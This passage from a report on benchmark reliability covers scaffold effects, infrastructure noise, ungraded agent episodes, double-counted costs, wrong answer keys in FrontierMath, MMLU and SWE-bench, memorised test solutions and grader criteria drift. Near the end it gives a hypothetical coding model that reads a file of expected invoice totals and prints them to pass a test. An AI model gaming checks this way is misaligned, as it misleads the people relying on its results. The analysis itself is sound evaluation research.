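If the three runs gave 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, s would be 0.01 and the grader would accept anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if a program gives the same number every time, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only in a late decimal place.

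The 17 points apply only to the Claude Code run, because the team checked only those answers. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives no corrected figure for the older scaffold. The team observes that many of the errors appear only when an agent is good enough to reach a right answer, sometimes by an unexpected route. The same corrections would therefore probably have added less to the older scaffold's 42%. Comparing the corrected 95% with other models' uncorrected scores has the same problem.

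The scaffold also affected other Claude models differently. These are their scores before any correction.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four models with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. Each score comes from one run on about 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's 9-point drop could be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point gain is far too large to be chance.

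The HAL team is unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. Liu and Han cite a result that makes the first explanation plausible. Models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points on another. HAL had assumed that one scaffold could serve all models fairly, but after this result the team began considering scaffolds matched to particular models.

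### Memory and time limits

The same model, scaffold and tasks can produce different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task, which two setups applied differently. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended amount and shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

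Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limit to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut container errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the model's score did not change significantly because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but raised the score by almost 4 points. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

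The gain above the threefold limit came from solutions that need a lot of memory. In the statistics task bn-fit-modify, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works with generous memory but crashes a small container before the model starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use few resources to models that can use many.

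The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responded more slowly under heavy traffic. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

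In its May 2026 update, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, some of which had failed because of unsuitable resource limits. For version 4.0, it followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources to find limits that would not affect the final score. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

### Episodes that never reached the grader

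Agents can also lose marks after finishing their work. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL and tau2-bench using only their published code and records, without running an agent or calling a model.

HAL tested nine models on tau-bench Airline with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for that benchmark, and the Generalist, meant to work on many. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and trailed with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy a lot.

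Liu first used the saved records to work out which episodes had reached the grader. Tau-bench adds the agent's actions to a list, and when the grader carries out the reference solution, its actions go into the same list. Liu compared the list with the tool calls in the model's own output and treated any unmatched actions as the grader's. By this test, the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

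The difference came from how the scaffolds ended a conversation. The Generalist did its work, sent the customer one last message and exited. If it had transferred the customer to a human, the transfer triggered the grader. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually did not reply to the last message with a stop marker, so the episode never formally ended, the grader did not run, and the harness recorded a score of 0.

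Liu then replayed the agent's actions from these episodes and applied the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which eliminated the 13-point gap. Tool-Calling's score barely changed because the grader had already marked nearly all its episodes. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
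|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Leaving out the ungraded episodes would also have given the wrong answer. Dividing 0.30 by the graded share of 0.51 gives about 0.59, well above 0.43, because the agent failed more often in the episodes the grader missed.

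Much of the gain came from a lenient rule. If the reference solution only reads the database, an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, even if it did nothing useful. The same rule had applied to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but the extra passes are weak evidence of skill. Tasks that require a database change give better evidence. On those, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in each of the 23 newly passed episodes the agent had made the required change itself.

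The scaffolds may still differ in quality despite the tie. They allow different numbers of steps, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's rules in the model's instructions, while with the Generalist the model has to open a file to read them. These differences may help some models and hurt others, but with 40 to 82 Generalist episodes per model, the results are too imprecise to tell. For o3, the standard error is about 8 points and the remaining gap is 11.

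The re-grade also keeps the benchmark's faults. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* states that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, such as wrong answer keys. Liu's original rule checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes in which they appeared in the middle. Liu corrected the figures and posted a notice.

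### Saved records and costs

The grader's actions appeared in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record listed the complete reference solution. Anyone who trains a model on these records, or uses them to count the agent's steps, would be including some of the grader's actions.

It also makes re-grading unreliable. Liu replayed the stored actions unchanged for tasks whose reference solution has at least two steps, and got the recorded mark in 70% of cases. Removing the grader's actions before the replay raised agreement to 92%.

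HAL's cost figures had a separate fault. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once in an outer layer of code and once in an inner layer, and the harness added up both. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct count. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, for example, listed $149.98 for a Claude Opus 4.1 run that had cost $74.99. Because the fault doubled only some of the costs, it changes which models look like good value.

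### Re-grading under new versions

Tau2-bench lets evaluators re-grade saved episodes after its grading code or success criteria change. Liu re-graded public records under four versions of the software, changing the code and the task data separately. The results differed widely across the three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of re-grading | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grading code | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order | Warning that scores were not comparable |
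| Airline | Success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 episodes changed result | List of task fixes, with no warning about comparability |
| Telecom | Tools available during replay | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points | A warning for each failed call, but no error |

The maintainers had announced a correction for banking and published scores from before and after it. In the episodes Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure. But some models gained more than others, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

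The airline change was to the specification. Nearly one episode in ten received a different mark for the same actions. Some marks went up and others went down, so the gains and losses partly cancelled. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks.

The telecom losses came from a bug in the re-grading program. Some agents run in a "solo" mode, in which they operate the customer's tools as well as their own. The program detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every call to those tools failed, and it graded the incomplete result anyway. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

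### The maintainers' response and Liu's checks

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them, and HAL added notices to its leaderboard warning that some costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference solution from saved records. HAL did not change the scores, costs or records themselves. By 3 November, the maintainers of tau-bench and tau2-bench had not replied to Liu's reports or adopted a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug.

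The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it gives no estimate of how common such faults are. Liu expects to find them in other benchmarks, because those also grade episodes only after they end, log calls in several layers, and change their grading code while leaving old scores posted. The argument is reasonable, but only audits of other leaderboards can test it.

Liu's first proposal is to publish the share of episodes that reached the grader. Readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known that the Generalist's true score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79. Epoch AI already publishes similar information for some runs. In its July 2025 test of Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 8 of 48 attempts had connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong. The published score was 2%, and without the errors it could have been at most 19%.

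For costs, Liu recommends counting each model call once and publishing the ratio of the total for all logged calls to this corrected total. A ratio of exactly 2 would indicate the double counting. Each saved action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader produced it. The grader should run the reference solution in a separate environment so that its actions cannot enter the agent's record.

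Every score should be reported with the versions of the grading code and task data used to produce it. A re-grade should list the tasks whose marks changed, and stop with an error if too many replayed calls return different results from the original calls. The telecom bug would have triggered this error. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what an update requires. A change in the first number means running the agents again, a change in the second means re-grading saved work, and a change in the third means the old scores are still valid.

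Liu also wants corrections to be distributed with the data, in a machine-readable file that lists the affected records. HAL's notices are on its website, where someone who downloaded the records before October may never see them.

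## Corrected answer keys and repaired tasks

Some benchmark tasks are faulty before any model runs, because the answer key is wrong or the question omits information needed to solve it. CORE-Bench had several such faults. In 2026, larger audits found them in more than a quarter of the tasks in two prominent benchmarks, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

### Three repairs

If only the answer key is wrong, maintainers can correct it and re-grade the saved answers. If the task text is wrong, they have to correct it and re-run the models. If they can't repair an item, they remove it, which changes the item set.

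In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected faults in two problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch re-graded the saved solutions. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings had solved that problem. The other fault was in the problem statement, so Epoch corrected the text and re-ran the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at "high" effort solved it. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth 2.1 percentage points.

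Re-running a model on a corrected problem reintroduces the element of chance in a single attempt. GPT-5.2 failed the corrected problem at "xhigh", a setting above "high", and might have solved it on another try. Models below the 10% cut-off kept their old mark and were not run on the corrected text. Skipping those runs is reasonable when such models rarely solve a Tier 4 problem.

Maintainers can sometimes choose whether to correct the answer key or the question. Epoch also found an error in the statement of a public FrontierMath problem, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, 281718171540. Changing the key to that number would have required only a re-grade. Epoch instead restored the intended question, which made those answers incorrect. It left the old scores unchanged because the public problems serve only as illustrations.

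The easiest repair is to remove the item. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests models on questions about contracts and other documents, dropped an item that had been marked only under the old answer key, rather than apply those marks to a new answer.

### The effect of wrong keys on a score

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's keys is wrong. Let a be the model's true accuracy, and k the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Then

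score = (1 − e)a + ek

If the model's true accuracy is the same on the faulty items as on the others, correcting every key gives a score of a. The correction therefore adds

a − [(1 − e)a + ek] = e(a − k)

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a model that never matches a wrong key can score at most 1 − e, so a perfect model scores 90% when 10% of the keys are wrong. If every model matches wrong keys at the same rate k, the wrong keys shrink the gaps between models but don't change their ranking. The ranking can change if k differs between models, as in this invented example with e = 0.10.

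| Model | True accuracy (a) | Matches wrong keys (k) | Score with faulty keys | Correction adds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | 85.5% | 9.5 points | 95% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.5 | 87.8% | 4.2 points | 92% |

Model B leads Model A by 2.3 points on the faulty keys but trails by 3 points after the maintainers correct them. With these accuracies, B leads on the faulty keys whenever its k exceeds A's by more than 0.27.

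When a question has a single right answer, an answer that matches a wrong key is itself wrong. If B in the example matches half the wrong keys, it can therefore be right on at most half of those items. Re-grading its saved answers would give it at most 87.8%, and A would lead by at least 7.2 points. B would reach 92% only if it worked out the answers to the faulty items for itself. On coding tasks, however, a program can be correct and also pass an unfairly strict test, so a and k can both be high, and re-grading could give B its full 92%.

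Some faulty specifications are too lenient. If a coding task's tests check only part of the requested feature, incomplete solutions pass, so k is greater than a and correcting the tests lowers the score.

Removing faulty items gives a higher score than correcting them if those items are unusually hard. Suppose 10% of the items are faulty, and model A would get 60% of them right after repair, against 95% of the rest. Its score would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5% with the items corrected and 95% with them removed, a difference of 3.5 points for the same model.

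### Why a model would match wrong keys

A model that works out its answers will match a wrong key only when it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If a model is right 92% of the time on four-option questions and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, k is about 0.08 / 3, or 0.027. The real figure may be higher because some mistakes are more tempting than others, but a k of 0.5 would need another explanation.

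The most likely explanation is that the model has seen the answer keys. Public benchmarks end up in training data, and a model that has memorised C as the answer to a question will output C whether or not it is right. Memorised keys raise scores on sound items too, but on faulty items a model that has memorised the key scores higher than one that solves the problem correctly.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. For one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task text did not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it then implemented it, expecting hidden tests to check for it.

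OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorised. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact task wording for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they had information that the task text left out.

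Models also retain officially corrected errors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about texts, such as EU laws, whose published version contained a serious error. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. In the remaining answers, they gave the erroneous version 45% of the time. A model could retain a wrong benchmark key in the same way, but the 45% does not estimate k because these errors were not in benchmark keys.

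Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but OpenAI lacks solutions to only 20 of the Tier 4 problems, so a moderate effect there could easily go undetected.

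Wrong keys offer a better test of whether a model has seen the answers. FrontierMath answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A model that gave the same wrong answer as a faulty key would either have repeated the problem author's mistake or have seen the key. After an audit, anyone with the model's saved answers and the old keys could count such matches.

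### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath rose steeply over 19 months.

| Date | Share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 5% | second review of a random subsample |
| October 2025 | 10% | cautious assumption; 7% estimated at release and 2% known but uncorrected |
| May 2026 | about a third | flagged in an AI-assisted review |
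| June 2026 | 42% | corrected or removed in version 2 |

The first figure comes from *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and the second review was an extra check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

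The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result. Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems and Tiers 1–3 lost less than 2%, so the change in the problem set matters much more for Tier 4. The changelog does not separate wrong keys from faulty problem statements, so it does not show how many of the 135 corrections needed only a re-grade.

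Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and their small size is probably why the mathematicians who reviewed the problems in 2024 missed so many. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours. A reviewer who follows the author's solution and finds the method sound can easily overlook a slip in a late step, while a model can redo the whole calculation many times.

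The errors had already affected conclusions about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled every run Epoch had on the private problems in Tiers 1–3. Models had solved 57% of them at least once, and more attempts seemed unlikely to raise the total above 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, the article estimated that about 20% were beyond the models of the time.

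But 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 later needed correction or removal, the same as the share of private problems that no run had solved. These may not be the same problems, because a model can sometimes guess what an ambiguous question means and give the expected answer. Still, the 10% allowance was far too small, and errors in the benchmark probably accounted for a good part of its apparent difficulty.

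Epoch reports that all models score higher on version 2 and rank in a similar order. The formula gives this pattern when no model often matches the wrong keys and models with similar accuracy gain similar amounts.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU is an older and much easier test whose answer keys have been public for years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) presented MMLU-Redux, a manual check of questions from all 57 subjects. Its annotators sorted the errors they found into types, including copying mistakes (for example, MMLU recorded C where the source gave B) and questions that lacked the context needed to answer them.

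Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for more incorrect answer keys in a study released on 1 December and described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

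The researchers could resolve 63 of the 69 cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose an option that differed from both the models' answer and the key. One faulty question asked what happens when the United States imports an entertainment system made in China. The key's answer was that both net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since GDP counts only domestic production.

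MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the 63 errors found through unanimous disagreement. It had also corrected 51 other keys in the comparison that unanimous disagreement missed. Unanimous disagreement thus found 34 of the 85 errors already known, or 40%. Together, the two methods found 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions. If unanimous disagreement found 40% of all wrong keys, the total would be about 158, or 3%.

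The wrong keys found by checking for unanimous answers matter least for comparing these twelve models. All twelve were marked wrong on each of those questions, so correcting the keys would give every model 61 more right answers, or 1.1 points, and leave the gaps between them unchanged. On the 51 questions whose wrong keys this check missed, the models did not all give the same answer, so some may have matched the wrong key while others were marked wrong for a correct answer.

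*From Small to Large* (2026) found the same division in medical tests. All twelve of its models missed the same 107 questions, so those questions could not affect the ranking. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer. The four leading models disagreed with one another on 445 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer keys and judged them wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 61% of the 107 questions and 13% of the 445. The 13% is more worrying because those questions determine which of the leading models comes first.

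### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500 good ones. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the tasks, requiring implementation details that the task text never mentioned. They were too wide in 18.8%, checking for functions that nobody had requested. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

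A task from the Python code checker pylint has tests that are too narrow. The task is to change how pylint draws diagrams, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer happened to choose. A solution that does the same work under another name fails before the tests check its behavior.

One task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. The original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

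The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Faulty tests therefore accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%, at least for any model that had not memorised the missing details. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests and the memorised solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

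### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after recommending it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

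As in SWE-bench Verified, the faults included overly strict tests and missing requirements, but some prompts also pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers labelled weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Its k is therefore at least 0.28, or at least 0.42 by the engineers' count. Weak tests, lucky naming choices and memorised fixes could all have contributed to these passes. OpenAI had earlier found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

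Critics objected to the audit's timing. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese news item, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), relays criticism that OpenAI had used the benchmark to advertise its models and disowned it right after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* had raised a similar suspicion, noting that contaminated tests can make a company's rivals look better, which would give the company a strategic reason to drop the tests.

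OpenAI's stated reason is that it uses these results in decisions about deployment and safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This fault differs from the ones OpenAI found, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI criticized the benchmark only because a competitor did well on it.

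The timing doesn't settle much, because a company can have a self-interested reason for publishing a correct finding. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders can't recompute the scores on the sound tasks and see whether Grok 4.5 keeps its lead over GPT-5.5. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on the cleaner subset if there is one.

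### Bias from using models to find errors

Models helped choose which items to check in the 2026 audits of all four benchmarks. This is efficient because wrong keys are common among the questions that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this in VQA v2, a set of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. For 13% of all questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among questions that every model failed, the share was 53%.

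Checking only failures is also one-sided, because reviewers find the wrong keys that lowered a model's score but never look at those that raised it. In the earlier example, model B would keep the 5 points it gets from matching wrong keys and gain more from any correction in its favour. A screen based on one model's failures also favours that model. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed a task whose tests suited o3's usual style but rejected equally good solutions from another company's model. The SWE-Bench Pro audit was better in this respect because it screened the tests themselves, and it also found some that were too weak.

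Maintainers may also mistake agreement among models for proof that the key is wrong. Yue and Vance's result encourages this, but MMLU is easy for current models, and on harder material models often share the same gap in knowledge. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed at the first attempt. According to the keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three tests, and 79% were wrong on the harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be faulty, but an implausible number would have to be faulty to explain the 79%.

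Manual checks also give mixed results. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three questions on which models had disagreed with the key. There was independent evidence against one key, another question was ambiguous, and on the third the models had chosen a wrong option. The study concludes that agreement against a key "warrants label review but is not evidence of a label error".

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used low scores to decide which answer keys to check. From a set of statistics exams, it flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, then compared the keys with the original exam materials. Two keys were wrong. The other flagged questions were difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question that the models could not use.

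Human review is only a partial safeguard if the reviewer can see the model's answer. A long, confident derivation can persuade someone who would have reached a different answer alone, which biases the corrected key towards the models' answers. Blind review guards against this by having people judge the item before they see the model's answer. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed an opinion from the task text, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the automated analysis. They assigned their final labels afterwards, so the analysis could still have influenced them. However, they called more tasks broken than the agents had, so they probably did not simply copy the agents' verdicts.

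Epoch AI did not say in its notices whether its reviewers worked blind. The AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems by May. The final count of 147 faulty problems is well above that, so the later work added problems to the first list.

Blind review does not control which items reach the reviewers. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, and people who expect faults may find more. Mixing in unflagged items, without telling the reviewers which are which, addresses this and shows how many errors the models missed. Ten of the 27 keys reviewed in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* were such controls, although the other 17 were selected deliberately. The reviewers upheld 10 of the 27 keys, rejected 14 as invalid or unsupported by the source, and called 3 borderline.

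SWE-Bench Pro has 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter did not flag and no engineer reviewed. If 5% of them were broken, that would add 22 broken tasks, or 3% of the benchmark. Engineers could test this with fairly little work by checking 60 of the 445 at random. If they found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

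## Changes in what counts as success

Correcting a wrong answer key restores the standard its author intended, but maintainers and graders sometimes change the standard itself, and they don't always notice.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a benchmark asks models to explain medicines to patients, and one rubric item reads "Names the main side effects." An answer that lists nausea, dizziness and swelling of the face gets 1. The maintainers then rewrite the item as "Names the main side effects and says which ones need a doctor", and the same answer gets 0. A rewrite of this kind in tau2-bench's airline tasks changed the result of nearly one episode in ten. Anyone can see such a change in the text, and the maintainers can re-grade every saved answer. But if the question never asked which side effects need a doctor, re-grading penalizes old answers for leaving out something the model wasn't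 asked for. To find out whether an old model could meet the new criterion, the maintainers would have to add it to the question and re-run the model.

Another item in the same benchmark reads "The explanation is concise". In January, when most answers are about 400 words long, the graders pass a 250-word answer. By June most answers are about 120 words long, and the graders fail that same answer. They now read the criterion more strictly, but its wording hasn't changed, so the rubric's version history doesn't show the shift. The maintainers can detect it only by having the graders mark some old answers again.

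In a coding benchmark, an item reads "The program prints the correct total for each of the 20 test invoices." The author assumed that a program would have to add up the invoices. A new model finds a file with the expected totals and writes a program that prints them. The program meets the criterion as written but not as intended, so the author has to decide which counts. No earlier model used the file, so marking old answers again would reveal nothing, and the decision affects only the new model's score.

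### Revising criteria while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes people changing their criteria as they graded model outputs. Nine practitioners who used language models in their companies' products tried EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built to help developers write automatic checks for such outputs. The standard task was to check how well a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

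EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. It then wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the participants graded outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen selected the checks that best matched these grades and reported how well they matched. Six participants began with the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria.

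Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which some of the extracted names were not proper nouns. After seeing more outputs, they required only that most of the names be proper nouns. The list "Nike, Paris, Serena Williams, shoes" would fail under their first reading and pass under their second.

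People also read the same criterion in different ways. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only checked for the "#" character, so it matched one person's grades but not the other's. A third participant was unsure what to do about hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

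Several participants realised that they needed to go back and change earlier grades. One twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grades can hide a change in what the grader considers acceptable.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they have judged some outputs. They add that replacing the model can cause further drift, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs people see. The study was small, and its participants were inventing criteria for an unfamiliar task, so it does not show how much experts drift when they apply a settled rubric. It also did not count how many grades changed. Benchmark authors can work out much of their criteria in a pilot before they publish. But a pilot can only use the models that exist at the time, and would not have warned the invoice task's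 author.

### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts' standards change over a few weeks. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically 23 days apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants did not know it would be repeated.

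The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual ratings were unstable, with a reliability between rounds of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to rule out chance with confidence. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

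The repeated idea mattered most for judging the AI system, because without it a reader would have had no reason to doubt the system's apparent improvement. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the system to select ideas that matched the first-round ratings, and the AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But the repeated idea gained 0.44 points without being changed, and subtracting that gain leaves a difference of −0.15. The confidence interval for the corrected figure is wide, from −0.77 to 0.45, so the system may still have improved.

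Graders can also merge criteria that a rubric keeps separate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated language models' answers over three rounds and reduced a detailed set of criteria to a few general impressions. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. If graders merge criteria in this way, separate marks for usefulness and comprehensiveness may reflect the same impression.

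### Rewording a rubric for an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the rubric in its prompt, so rewording the rubric can change the judge's marks even if the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. A judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items when the wording changes. Judges also vary between runs of an identical prompt, so evaluators need repeated runs with the same wording to determine how much of the disagreement comes from the rewording.

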